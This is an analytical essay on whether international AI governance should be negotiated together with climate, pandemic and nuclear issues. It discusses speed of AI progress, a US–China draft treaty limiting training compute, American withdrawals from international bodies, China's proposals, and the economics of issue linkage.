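A club still needs its members' confidence. In the 2000s, the United States under George W. Bush founded a six-country partnership on low-carbon technology that included China and India. But parts of his administration remained hostile to any climate policy, so the other members doubted they would receive what he had promised. His government then started a larger group of sixteen.

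How a club chooses its members also matters. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international institutions and agreements on AI. The Western-led ones tend to admit countries that share certain values and to concentrate on rights and safety. China's government has proposed an organisation, WAICO, that would admit any sovereign state and concentrate on economic development. As of June 2026, it had a name and a host city but no specified budget or voting rules.

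Countries with similar values may find it easier to agree, but a club of such countries may leave out China. An arms control club instead brings rivals together because they threaten each other, as at the Shenzhen summit.

Klein and Patrick recommend a regime complex for AI, with different members for different tasks. All countries might help assess the science, a smaller group might deal with some of the security risks, and companies might join the bodies where governments need their expertise. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* likewise advises against consolidating AI governance and recommends including more governments and civil society groups in the existing network.

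### Gaps between the bodies

People who favour linking can reply that specialised bodies leave some problems uncovered, as has already happened with AI in nuclear command. Klein and Patrick acknowledge that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that governments dissatisfied with one forum can move to a more favourable one or create a rival.

In the preface to the volume that contains Barrett's chapter, the International Task Force on Global Public Goods similarly concedes that separate institutions help experts specialise, but warns that they can miss opportunities and set the wrong priorities. It gives the example of WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox, which may have succeeded only because of a pause in Sudan's long civil war. WHO had neither the means nor the authority to stop the fighting.

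The smallpox campaign also struggled to raise money, even though health experts had made one of the best investment cases in history. International donors needed to provide only about $100 million, and eradication went on to save the world around $1.35 billion a year. Yet voluntary contributions from governments trickled in, even when the Horn of Africa was the last place with the disease.

Competition for funds can be hard to see from inside a single negotiation. *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* criticizes the work of supplying these goods as "compartmentalized and scattered", and for often drawing its money from development aid. Suppose a country has an aid budget of 100, with 40 for climate and 30 for health. Its climate negotiators promise another 10, and the finance ministry takes it from health. The negotiators at the climate conference celebrate an increase of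 a quarter, while health programmes lose a third of their money. A leader who had to answer for both budgets at the same meeting would find it harder to move the money this way.

The four negotiations also compete for time, because presidents and foreign ministers can attend only so many summits. Specialists tend to assume that their own subject deserves more attention, and none of them is responsible for deciding which subjects should get less.

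Supporters of separate negotiations can answer that setting priorities among these issues is a job for each country's cabinet, which already has to choose between schools, hospitals and defence. That is partly true, but a cabinet sees only its own budget. If ten donors all move money from health to climate in the same year, each may assume that the others are still paying for disease surveillance. An organisation that published all the donors' plans together could expose this problem, and governments could create one without merging any talks.

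The war in Sudan is a harder objection to answer, because better accounting would not have stopped it. WHO needed help from people with authority over peace and security, but only in one country and for a limited time. That is a much smaller request than a joint negotiation on health and war.

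## The case for treating AI first, or with fewer companions

Many of the people most worried about AI prefer a shorter list of dangers. On 30 May 2023, nine months before the joint letter, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They called for making the prevention of human extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention climate change, although several climate scientists signed it.

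The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives no reason for leaving out climate change, but the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, did explain the comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics. He wanted people working on AI to hold the kind of discussions that nuclear scientists held before the atomic bomb existed. Most people had not thought about pandemics before COVID-19, he added, so it was "not too early" to set up institutions for AI. Both comparisons are about preparing in advance, which climate change would have illustrated less well because governments had already been negotiating about it for three decades.

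According to *OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants back warning about extinction risk*, a news report on the launch, the organisers said they kept the statement short because they worried that debate about AI's other harms would drown out a message about the most severe ones. Critics accused the organisers of distracting attention from current problems, such as bias and the energy used to train models. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. That is reasonable, but it would also have been a reason to include climate change.

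On the day of the launch, supporters argued in the forum discussion *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* about the omission of climate change. One was surprised, because he thought the world was handling climate change better than any other major risk. He also thought it would not be very reassuring if AI received only as much attention as pandemics and nuclear war. Others were glad climate change was missing, arguing that AI involves far fewer actors, that an AI disaster could be much more sudden, and that many potential supporters would refuse to rank AI with climate change.

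Rethink Priorities, a research group, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey, 36% of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, and they named climate change particularly often. But many also objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, so even a shorter list draws complaints.

### Speed

The strongest reason to put AI first is that it may advance faster than diplomacy usually moves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026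 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, the time between one climate COP and the next. WHO's members took about four years to adopt the pandemic agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine, on and off, to negotiate START, their 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Nine years would allow 30 doublings, or growth by a factor of about a billion, which is absurd as a forecast. But diplomats who worked that slowly on AI could have little idea what they would end up regulating.

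AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one leading company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

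There is good reason to doubt that extrapolation, because models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, and much research cannot be checked that way. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

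Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if real-world performance improved as quickly as METR's measure, it would be about a year and a half behind. Naam thinks it is improving much more slowly, in which case governments have longer. They would still need to move faster than they did on pandemics to be confident of acting in time.

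The need for speed is a good argument against a package deal, because AI rules would have to wait for agreement on warheads and climate finance. It is a weaker argument against working on all four issues at once, since governments mostly send different officials to each negotiation. It also counts against an AI-only treaty, which could easily take four years to negotiate.

### Fewer countries at the start

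Supporters of AI-only talks hope that the talks will move faster with few participants. Most frontier AI companies are in the United States or China, so those two governments could begin without the nearly 200 that attend a climate COP. By September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

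In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each could then hold back without trusting the other, because it would have enough evidence that the other was holding back too.

But a deal between two countries would only be a start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The United States and China would have to use that time to bring in everyone else.

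### Avoiding the argument over climate change

Another worry is that people who oppose action on climate change would come to oppose AI governance too. In the 2023 forum discussion, one commenter predicted that American campaigners who compared AI to climate change would be attacked from the left for not caring enough about the climate, and from the right by people who concluded that AI risk was just as "fake/political" as climate change.

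AI does not yet divide Americans in the same way. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from that October in which 64% of Americans, including a majority in each party, thought AI was developing too fast. A campaign for AI rules therefore has more to lose from a partisan label than a clean energy campaign, which already has one. This does not show that mentioning climate change would drive people away, but researchers can test that.

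It may also be too late to keep energy out of AI governance. According to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026), about two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, and many blame AI companies for their electricity bills. But people can object to a higher bill without taking a view on global warming, so this opposition need not follow the old party lines.

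### Ranking the dangers

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, often compare problems by scale, neglect and tractability. Scale is how much harm a problem could do. Neglect matters because the first person to work on a problem can usually achieve more than the ten-thousandth. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve.

The scale of each risk can be taken from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Suppose that a 10% increase in spending on any of these would remove 1% of that risk, so that all four are equally tractable. The spending figures below are invented.

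| Danger | Risk over the century | Yearly spending | Risk removed by an extra $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | $1 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | $10 billion | 0.0033 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | $1 billion | 0.001 points |
| Climate change | 0.1% | $1,000 billion | 0.000001 points |

AI ranks first and climate change last, which matches the choice of dangers in the 2023 statement. Nuclear war and climate change have the same estimated risk, so most of the gap between them comes from how neglected each one is.

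The ranking depends on its assumptions. If the risk from AI were a hundred times harder to reduce, AI would fall below pandemics and tie with nuclear war. This is plausible, since nobody has shown how to make superintelligence safe. Ord's figures count only catastrophes that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Climate change can kill many people without doing either, and anyone who gives those deaths more weight will rank it higher. But in this example, the scale of climate change would have to be a thousand times larger to match nuclear war.

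People who use this method sometimes disagree about whether tractability should count. In the forum discussion, one commenter would not call the ozone hole a major risk because governments had solved it so easily. Another replied that a risk should be judged by the damage it would do if nobody intervened. The first approach is better for deciding where to send money next, but the second is better for deciding what to warn people about, which is closer to what an open letter does.

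A donor with $100 million has to choose between causes, but a government can reduce emissions and regulate AI in the same year. The ranking may help a government decide which of the two deserves more of its best officials, but it is no guide to whether to negotiate on them separately.

### Proposals for AI alone

The Future of Life Institute has tried both approaches. On 22 October 2025, twenty months after the joint letter, it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the signatories as coming from across the ideological spectrum.

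The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute took such pairings as a sign that both Republicans and Democrats want rules for AI. Mary Robinson, who chaired The Elders at the time of the joint letter, also signed, so she evidently saw no conflict between the two campaigns.

By September 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, about 50 times as many as the joint letter. The narrower subject does not explain the whole difference, because AI was much more prominent in late 2025 than in early 2024, and the newer statement had Prince Harry's support and a great deal of press coverage.

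The institute also published a poll of Americans in which 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have read the poll generously, counting everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development.

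The signatories did not explain which governments would enforce the prohibition, or how. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to answer both questions in their draft treaty. Any country could join, but the agreement would be run by an Executive Council with only the United States and China as initial members. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff.

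The main limits apply to training, the process that gives a model its abilities. The draft measures a training run by its number of arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty would ban it. Some models that already existed in 2025 had exceeded this limit.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone could go ahead without permission.

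To check this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. They would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Someone could still cheat with a small hidden cluster, but it would take a long time. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

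Counting chips isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now could produce a model that would take 81 times as many today. Their draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and uses interviews and whistleblower protections to help detect violations. It also lets the head of the technical staff tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, which is much faster than amending a climate treaty. The tighter limits would hold for 30 days, after which either council member could reject them.

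The research ban is probably the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages.

AI Futures' *AI 2040* uses a scenario to set out a less restrictive plan than that of Scher and colleagues, who would stop the race. It would slow the race and let more countries take part. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, but companies continue to improve their systems gradually. Developers make all AI research public, so governments can see what others are doing, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

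### What other countries would want

The two-country design makes agreement easier, but it gives other countries a good reason to complain. Under the draft treaty, a French company would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to carry out a medium-sized training run. The French government might be invited to the council's discussions but would have no vote. If France stayed out of the treaty, members would try to deny it AI chips and could impose sanctions.

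Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to countries that join, and they expect the council to admit more members over time. Other governments may want more in return, and even China might if it were far enough behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical deal in which inspectors mainly monitor the United States, because it has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a far more capable system. China might receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains in return for accepting a slower American programme instead of a halt.

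Smaller countries already have some bargaining power. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes "swing countries" that benefit from the rivalry between the two AI powers. Kazakhstan, for example, attracts investment from both. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, notes that India and the Gulf states are also becoming suppliers of AI to poorer countries. No middle power can match the leaders alone, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some real choice by acting together.

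A deal between Washington and Beijing could weaken this position, because a country cannot play two suppliers against each other once they have agreed on common terms. Gideon Rachman is pessimistic even without such a deal, writing in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

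Supporters of a two-power deal can reply that these countries already face the danger and have little say over it, which is Vashistha's (2026) complaint in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. A deal that made catastrophe less likely would protect them even if they had no vote. This is true, but the two powers might not choose the level of safety that other countries would want. Suppose that continued AI development has a 1% chance of causing a global disaster and that most of the profits go to American and Chinese companies. Their governments might think the risk worthwhile, while a country that shared the danger but hardly any of the profits would not. García Herrero believes that neither government intends to slow down.

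The Elders want the United States and China to start the negotiations, but also want everyone affected by AI to have a say in decisions about it. Governments that join before the two powers have settled the limits can ask for technology, money or stricter rules in return for their support, while those that join later may have to accept the terms or go without chips.

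## Those who reject the agenda: sovereignty, rival packages and doubts about the framing

People who want governments to deal with AI first, or on its own, still want international rules for it. By contrast, Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

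Kratsios gave his reasons in the rest of his speech, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He would leave decisions to citizens, statesmen and sovereign nations. Like the agenda's supporters, he grouped climate change with the risks of AI, but he did so to reject both, dismissing "climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk", along with social equity, as ideological fixations.

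No other government spoke against global governance of AI that week, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The analysis attributes the American position partly to a belief that international rules would slow the United States in its race with China, and partly to a fear that China's government has too much influence over the bodies that would write them. The position was fairly new, since the United States had endorsed a set of international AI principles in Trump's first term and helped found a partnership of governments to promote them. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

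Russia's representative was more worried about the danger, telling the Security Council that a race to build AI could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity. But Russia doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate, and complained that Western states held too many of its 15 seats. A government can evidently accept the campaigners' description of the threat and still reject the institution they propose.

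### The American withdrawals

Trump began withdrawing the United States from WHO and the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The WHO withdrawal was complete on 22 January 2026. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) blamed WHO for mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and being unable to show that it was independent of its members' political influence. The Paris withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025).

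Trump went much further on 7 January 2026. His memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) ordered his government to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. They include the climate convention, the IPCC, the UN Register of Conventional Arms and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The United States formally remains a party to the climate convention until 27 February 2027, the departure date given in the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026).

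The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) justifies the whole list of withdrawals by accusing many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" that conflict with American sovereignty. It also says taxpayers have spent billions on them with little return. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the United States was turning its back on the world. In the Washington Examiner's *Rubio defends Trump withdrawal from 66 international orgs*, he describes the withdrawals as rejecting an "outdated model of multilateralism" in which Americans pay for everyone else.

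These are different complaints. A government that thinks WHO performed badly might return if WHO improved, and one that thinks it pays too much might return for a lower fee. But better management won't win back a government that objects to any outside authority. The administration has not applied this last objection consistently. The memorandum does not mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors have more intrusive powers than any climate body. Those inspectors mainly check other countries, which may make them easier for Washington to accept.

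The administration has also sometimes overstated the authority it was resisting. In July 2025 it rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report outbreaks. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claims that the amended rules would let WHO order global lockdowns, but the regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice.

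UN officials gave a similar answer on AI. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, told Kratsios that regulation would remain with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News report. This is true of the UN's new panel and dialogue, but it may not hold for what follows them. António Guterres now wants independent oversight, and some campaigners want foreign inspectors in data centres. People who oppose global authority over AI are right that these proposals lead towards it.

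A better reply is that countries use their sovereignty when they sign treaties. The United States let Russian inspectors into its missile bases under New START because it wanted to inspect Russia's. Simon Stiell, the head of the climate convention's secretariat, also appealed to self-interest in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), saying the United States had helped create the convention and the Paris Agreement because both were entirely in its national interest.

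Yoshua Bengio, who also addressed the Security Council, reversed the argument about sovereignty by warning governments not to cede it to AI companies "or the models they deploy". He wanted states to see and control enough of AI development to keep companies from making very important decisions behind closed doors. Governments could do much of this under their own laws. The case for an international agreement depends on Bengio's further claim that the danger crosses borders, so a country could not protect itself by controlling only its own companies.

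The American objection would also apply to a treaty on AI alone. Dropping climate change from the agenda would remove one of Kratsios's complaints, but he would still oppose an international body with authority over AI. He does not reject every agreement between governments, since he told the Council he favoured "dealmaking and diplomacy". In November 2026 Trump agreed with Xi Jinping that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which required no new institution.

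### The Shenzhen declaration

The administration has also shown that it will combine several global issues when it likes the combination. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders, and it lasted about 80 minutes. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points:

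- As permanent members of the Security Council, the three countries committed to reforming the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges and "conform to its fundamental mission of international peace and security".
- They intend to refine and sell more petroleum, which they say will benefit every country.
- They agreed that state consent and the immunity of state officials are of paramount importance, and that the International Criminal Court (ICC) and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
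- They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention AI, climate change or pandemics. It also leaves out the wars in Ukraine and Iran, although Trump said he had raised both that day, as ABC News' *China and Russia say they and US agree on UN reforms* (2026) reported.

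The petroleum plan was a response to the energy crisis caused by the war in Iran, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump, Xi and Putin Back UN Reform, Oil Boost and Nuclear Talks* (2026). Attacks had repeatedly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Middle East's oil passes. A shortage of refined products such as petrol and diesel quickly raises the price of transport and food. The three presidents gave no quantity or end date, so it is unclear whether they meant a temporary increase. They said nothing about clean energy, which would also make countries less dependent on the strait.

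The point about the ICC is easier to explain because none of the three countries is a member, the court wants to arrest Putin, and the United States has imposed heavy sanctions on it and its officials over recent investigations. A month earlier, in *Defend the International Criminal Court or give a green light*, The Elders had called those sanctions "an unprecedented attack on the international rule of law" and asked the court's 125 members to defend it. They warned that the sanctions are due to come fully into force in April 2027 and could cut the court off from banking and other essential services. Upholding the rule of law was one of the tests of long-view leadership in the 2024 letter, so the disagreement between The Elders and the three presidents extended beyond oil.

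The commitment to UN reform is vague, but its wording fits the American view that the UN should concentrate on peace and security and do less about climate and development. But the January memorandum also withdrew the United States from the UN's Peacebuilding Commission and Peacebuilding Fund. Amnesty International had already said in *International withdrawals are a vindictive effort to tear apart a global system* (2026) that this directly contradicts Washington's calls for the UN to put peace first.

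Only the nuclear point overlaps with The Elders' requests, and it is modest. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls it "useful but woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had already made the statement about nuclear war in 2022, and that time they added that their ultimate goal was a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. Kimball wants them to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START.

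China's government has traditionally refused to discuss arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The one hint of a shift was that Xi did not repeat this condition in his published statement, as the Arms Control Association noticed. But Trump told Fox News that morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its own build-up, and called this "a hard thing" for him to do. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000.

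### Which issues great powers choose to combine

The Shenzhen declaration covers four subjects, but none of its promises depends on another. The United States can presumably start the nuclear dialogue even if Russia refines no more oil. So the text shows neither issue linkage nor a package deal, though the presidents may have made trades in private. It is closer to the 2024 letter, which also listed several subjects side by side, though this list was written by people in power.

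They chose subjects on which they already agreed, or could agree without giving up much. Putin and Trump both had a quarrel with the court. All three could welcome more fuel, and a dialogue commits nobody to giving up a warhead. Most of the burden falls on outsiders, such as victims who want the court to hear their cases. The Elders' list would require much more of great powers, which would have to help pay for clean energy, limit their arsenals, share vaccines and restrain their most valuable technology companies.

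This suggests that powerful governments are willing to discuss several global issues together, but that the combination will reflect their interests. The Shenzhen declaration moved slightly toward The Elders' position on nuclear weapons and away from it on fossil fuels. Anyone who wants to give small groups of great powers a broader agenda has to consider that those powers might fill it with subjects like these.

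The Elders can reply that the presidents' choices are exactly what they complain about, since leaders who worry about the price of petrol before the next election will agree to produce more of it. They can also take some encouragement from the meeting, because three rivals agreed on a text while one was at war in Europe and another in the Middle East. But although the Elders' complaint explains why the presidents chose badly, it doesn't show what would persuade them to choose differently.

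### China's offer

China's government has a more developed package, which overlaps with the joint agenda much more than the Shenzhen declaration does. In September 2025 Xi announced the Global Governance Initiative, a set of principles for reforming international institutions. Its first principle is the equality of sovereign states. Later that month Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the Security Council that the initiative provided guidance for governing new fields, including AI.

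Ma wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI. He said AI must remain under human control and called on major powers to avoid an arms race. He also wanted countries to stop "decoupling" their supply chains and to remove artificial barriers to technology, by which he mainly meant American export controls, according to CSIS. He promised 200 training programmes for developing countries. His proposals therefore combine global rules for AI, which many campaigners want, with access to foreign technology, which China's industry wants.

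That combination would complicate several AI safety plans that rely on controlling where advanced chips go, including the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If governments removed the barriers first, they would lose a way to enforce the rules. If they kept them until China accepted inspections, China's government could say that the rules were only a new version of the export controls. A deal might settle both matters at once, but the two governments would have to agree on the order of the steps.

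China's proposed AI organisation, WAICO, could give poorer countries a forum that Washington does not dominate. At the launch of the UN dialogue, China's representatives warned against letting AI governance become a game for a "club of wealthy nations". CSIS thinks the Chinese Communist Party also sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain influence.

The offer can still have value if the motive is selfish, since most successful treaties serve their members' interests. The more useful question is what China would accept. Its government has been readier to endorse human control in general than to be bound by it. For example, China did not vote for the December 2025 UN resolution that demanded human control of nuclear command systems. Supporters of a joint agenda can welcome China's support for the UN and still ask whether China would let inspectors into its data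 centres.

### Harms that have already happened

Some researchers who study AI's effects on society have a different objection. They want stronger rules for AI companies but think that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this argument in March 2023, in reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter about pausing AI, which had cited their well-known paper on the risks of large language models. They complained that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future systems and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose what data they train on and to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media.

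A related complaint is that talk of extinction flatters AI companies. It implies that their products are extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors, and it makes their engineers look like the only people who understand the danger well enough to manage it. Warnings about what "AI" might do can also obscure the fact that people in a company decided to build a system and sell it.

This criticism fits the 2023 extinction statement better than the joint letter, because the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement. It also cannot explain why scientists with no product to sell share the worry. The Elders blame the industry's profit-driven companies for much of the risk.

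But the critics have found a real weakness in the joint letter, whose signatories cited visible harm from every danger except AI. They could have cited visible harm from AI too, as Bengio did at the Security Council. He discussed the possible loss of human control over AI, but he also mentioned deepfakes and chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises.

Bengio gives the usual reply to these critics, that present and future harms come from the same companies and some rules would reduce both. Independent testing could catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as one that helps someone make a weapon. Other rules would reduce only one kind of harm, so governments that care about both will need some separate rules. A limit on computing power could miss a small model that unfairly rejects job applicants, and a fair-hiring law would not prevent an AI system from escaping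 control.

Nataša Pirc Musar, the president of Slovenia and a former data protection lawyer, is sceptical about AI's abilities but still wants the UN to act. She told the Council that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent", because it depends on human knowledge and "hallucinates all the time". Yet she agreed with Guterres that it is an existential threat as well as a great opportunity, and asked for regular briefings on it. These views are compatible, because an unreliable system can be dangerous when it is connected to a weapon.

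Critics who focus on AI's present harms object to advocates grouping AI with the other threats on the grounds that it could cause extinction. They accept global rules, and many want more of them. Whether extinction warnings distract the public is a separate question that researchers can test.

### Access, finance and debt

Several poorer countries told the same Security Council meeting that they were more worried about being left out of AI than about AI becoming too powerful. Algeria's foreign minister said Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He added that only 38% of the continent has internet coverage, compared with more than 68% worldwide, and that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members have adopted the necessary regulations.

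Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the technology and the data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said the subject was "quite visceral" for Africans because ships had carried them into slavery and gunpowder had devastated them. He wanted global rules partly to limit the power of the few countries and companies that develop AI. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or a "technological monopoly".

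These speakers all wanted more global governance than the United States did, and they wanted to combine safety with access to technology. They disagree with the joint agenda about what comes first and who decides. A government that cannot provide reliable internet has good reason to be impatient with a discussion of superintelligence, especially if the eventual rules could make computing power harder to obtain.

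Safety and access can conflict, because if many more countries could build frontier AI, any agreement to restrain it would need many more members. But most of what these ministers asked for was more basic, such as data centres, training and laws. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford who also spoke to the Council, argued for smaller systems that need less data and computing power, and for models that work well in more languages. Governments could help with most of this without spreading the most dangerous capabilities.

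Debt is a further concern, and none of the four requests in the 2024 letter deals with it. Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue and pays 40 in interest, leaving 60 for everything else. If disease surveillance and cleaner power cost another 10, it must cut spending on schools, hospitals and other services by a sixth. If its lenders reduced the interest to 30, it could pay for both without cutting anything. Mia Mottley made a version of this case as prime minister of Barbados. In 2022 she launched the Bridgetown Initiative to seek cheaper long-term finance and loans that let a country suspend its payments after a disaster.

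Advocates of the joint agenda can point out that two of their four requests, for clean-energy finance and an "equitable" pandemic treaty, already involve helping poorer countries. Guterres made closing the gap in AI capacity one of his four priorities at the Security Council, and had published options for financing it the month before, but those options are voluntary. The 2026 Ebola outbreak was spreading at the time, and donors had paid only a third of what they had promised for it. Poorer countries may therefore reasonably want to receive the money before they agree to the rules.

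## Does tying issues together help states agree?

A poor country that refuses to accept rules until it receives funding is using issue linkage to hold out. Supporters of linkage hope it can also help governments agree to deals that one side or the other would reject if they covered only one issue.

### The arithmetic of a package

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued that linking issues can benefit governments on both sides, just as two people can both gain by swapping things they value differently. But they thought that in most of the well-publicised attempts at linkage, a country that was dominant on one issue, or could veto agreement on it, was trying to get its way on others.

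Suppose two countries, North and South, are negotiating about issues X, Y and Z. The table shows what each would gain or lose from an agreement.

| Agreement on | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | +5 | −2 |
| Y alone | −3 | +6 |
| X and Y together | +2 | +4 |
| Z alone | −4 | +1 |
| X, Y and Z together | −2 | +5 |

South refuses X and North refuses Y, so separate negotiations produce no agreement. If they agree on X and Y together, North gains 2 and South gains 4.

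South would like to add Z, but North's total would then fall to −2 and it would reject the deal. South could pay North 3 to accept all three issues, leaving North with 1 and South with 2, but both would do better to drop Z and keep their gains of 2 and 4.

Money can also replace a package. If North paid South 3 to accept X, North would gain 2 and South would gain 1 without any agreement on Y. Governments often find it politically awkward to pay one another, which is one reason they trade concessions instead.

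James Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, pointed out that negotiators often choose which issues and parties to include, and that these choices can decide the outcome. Removing an issue may therefore help as much as adding one. Larger packages also take more work to negotiate, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the early theorists of linkage stressed this drawback.

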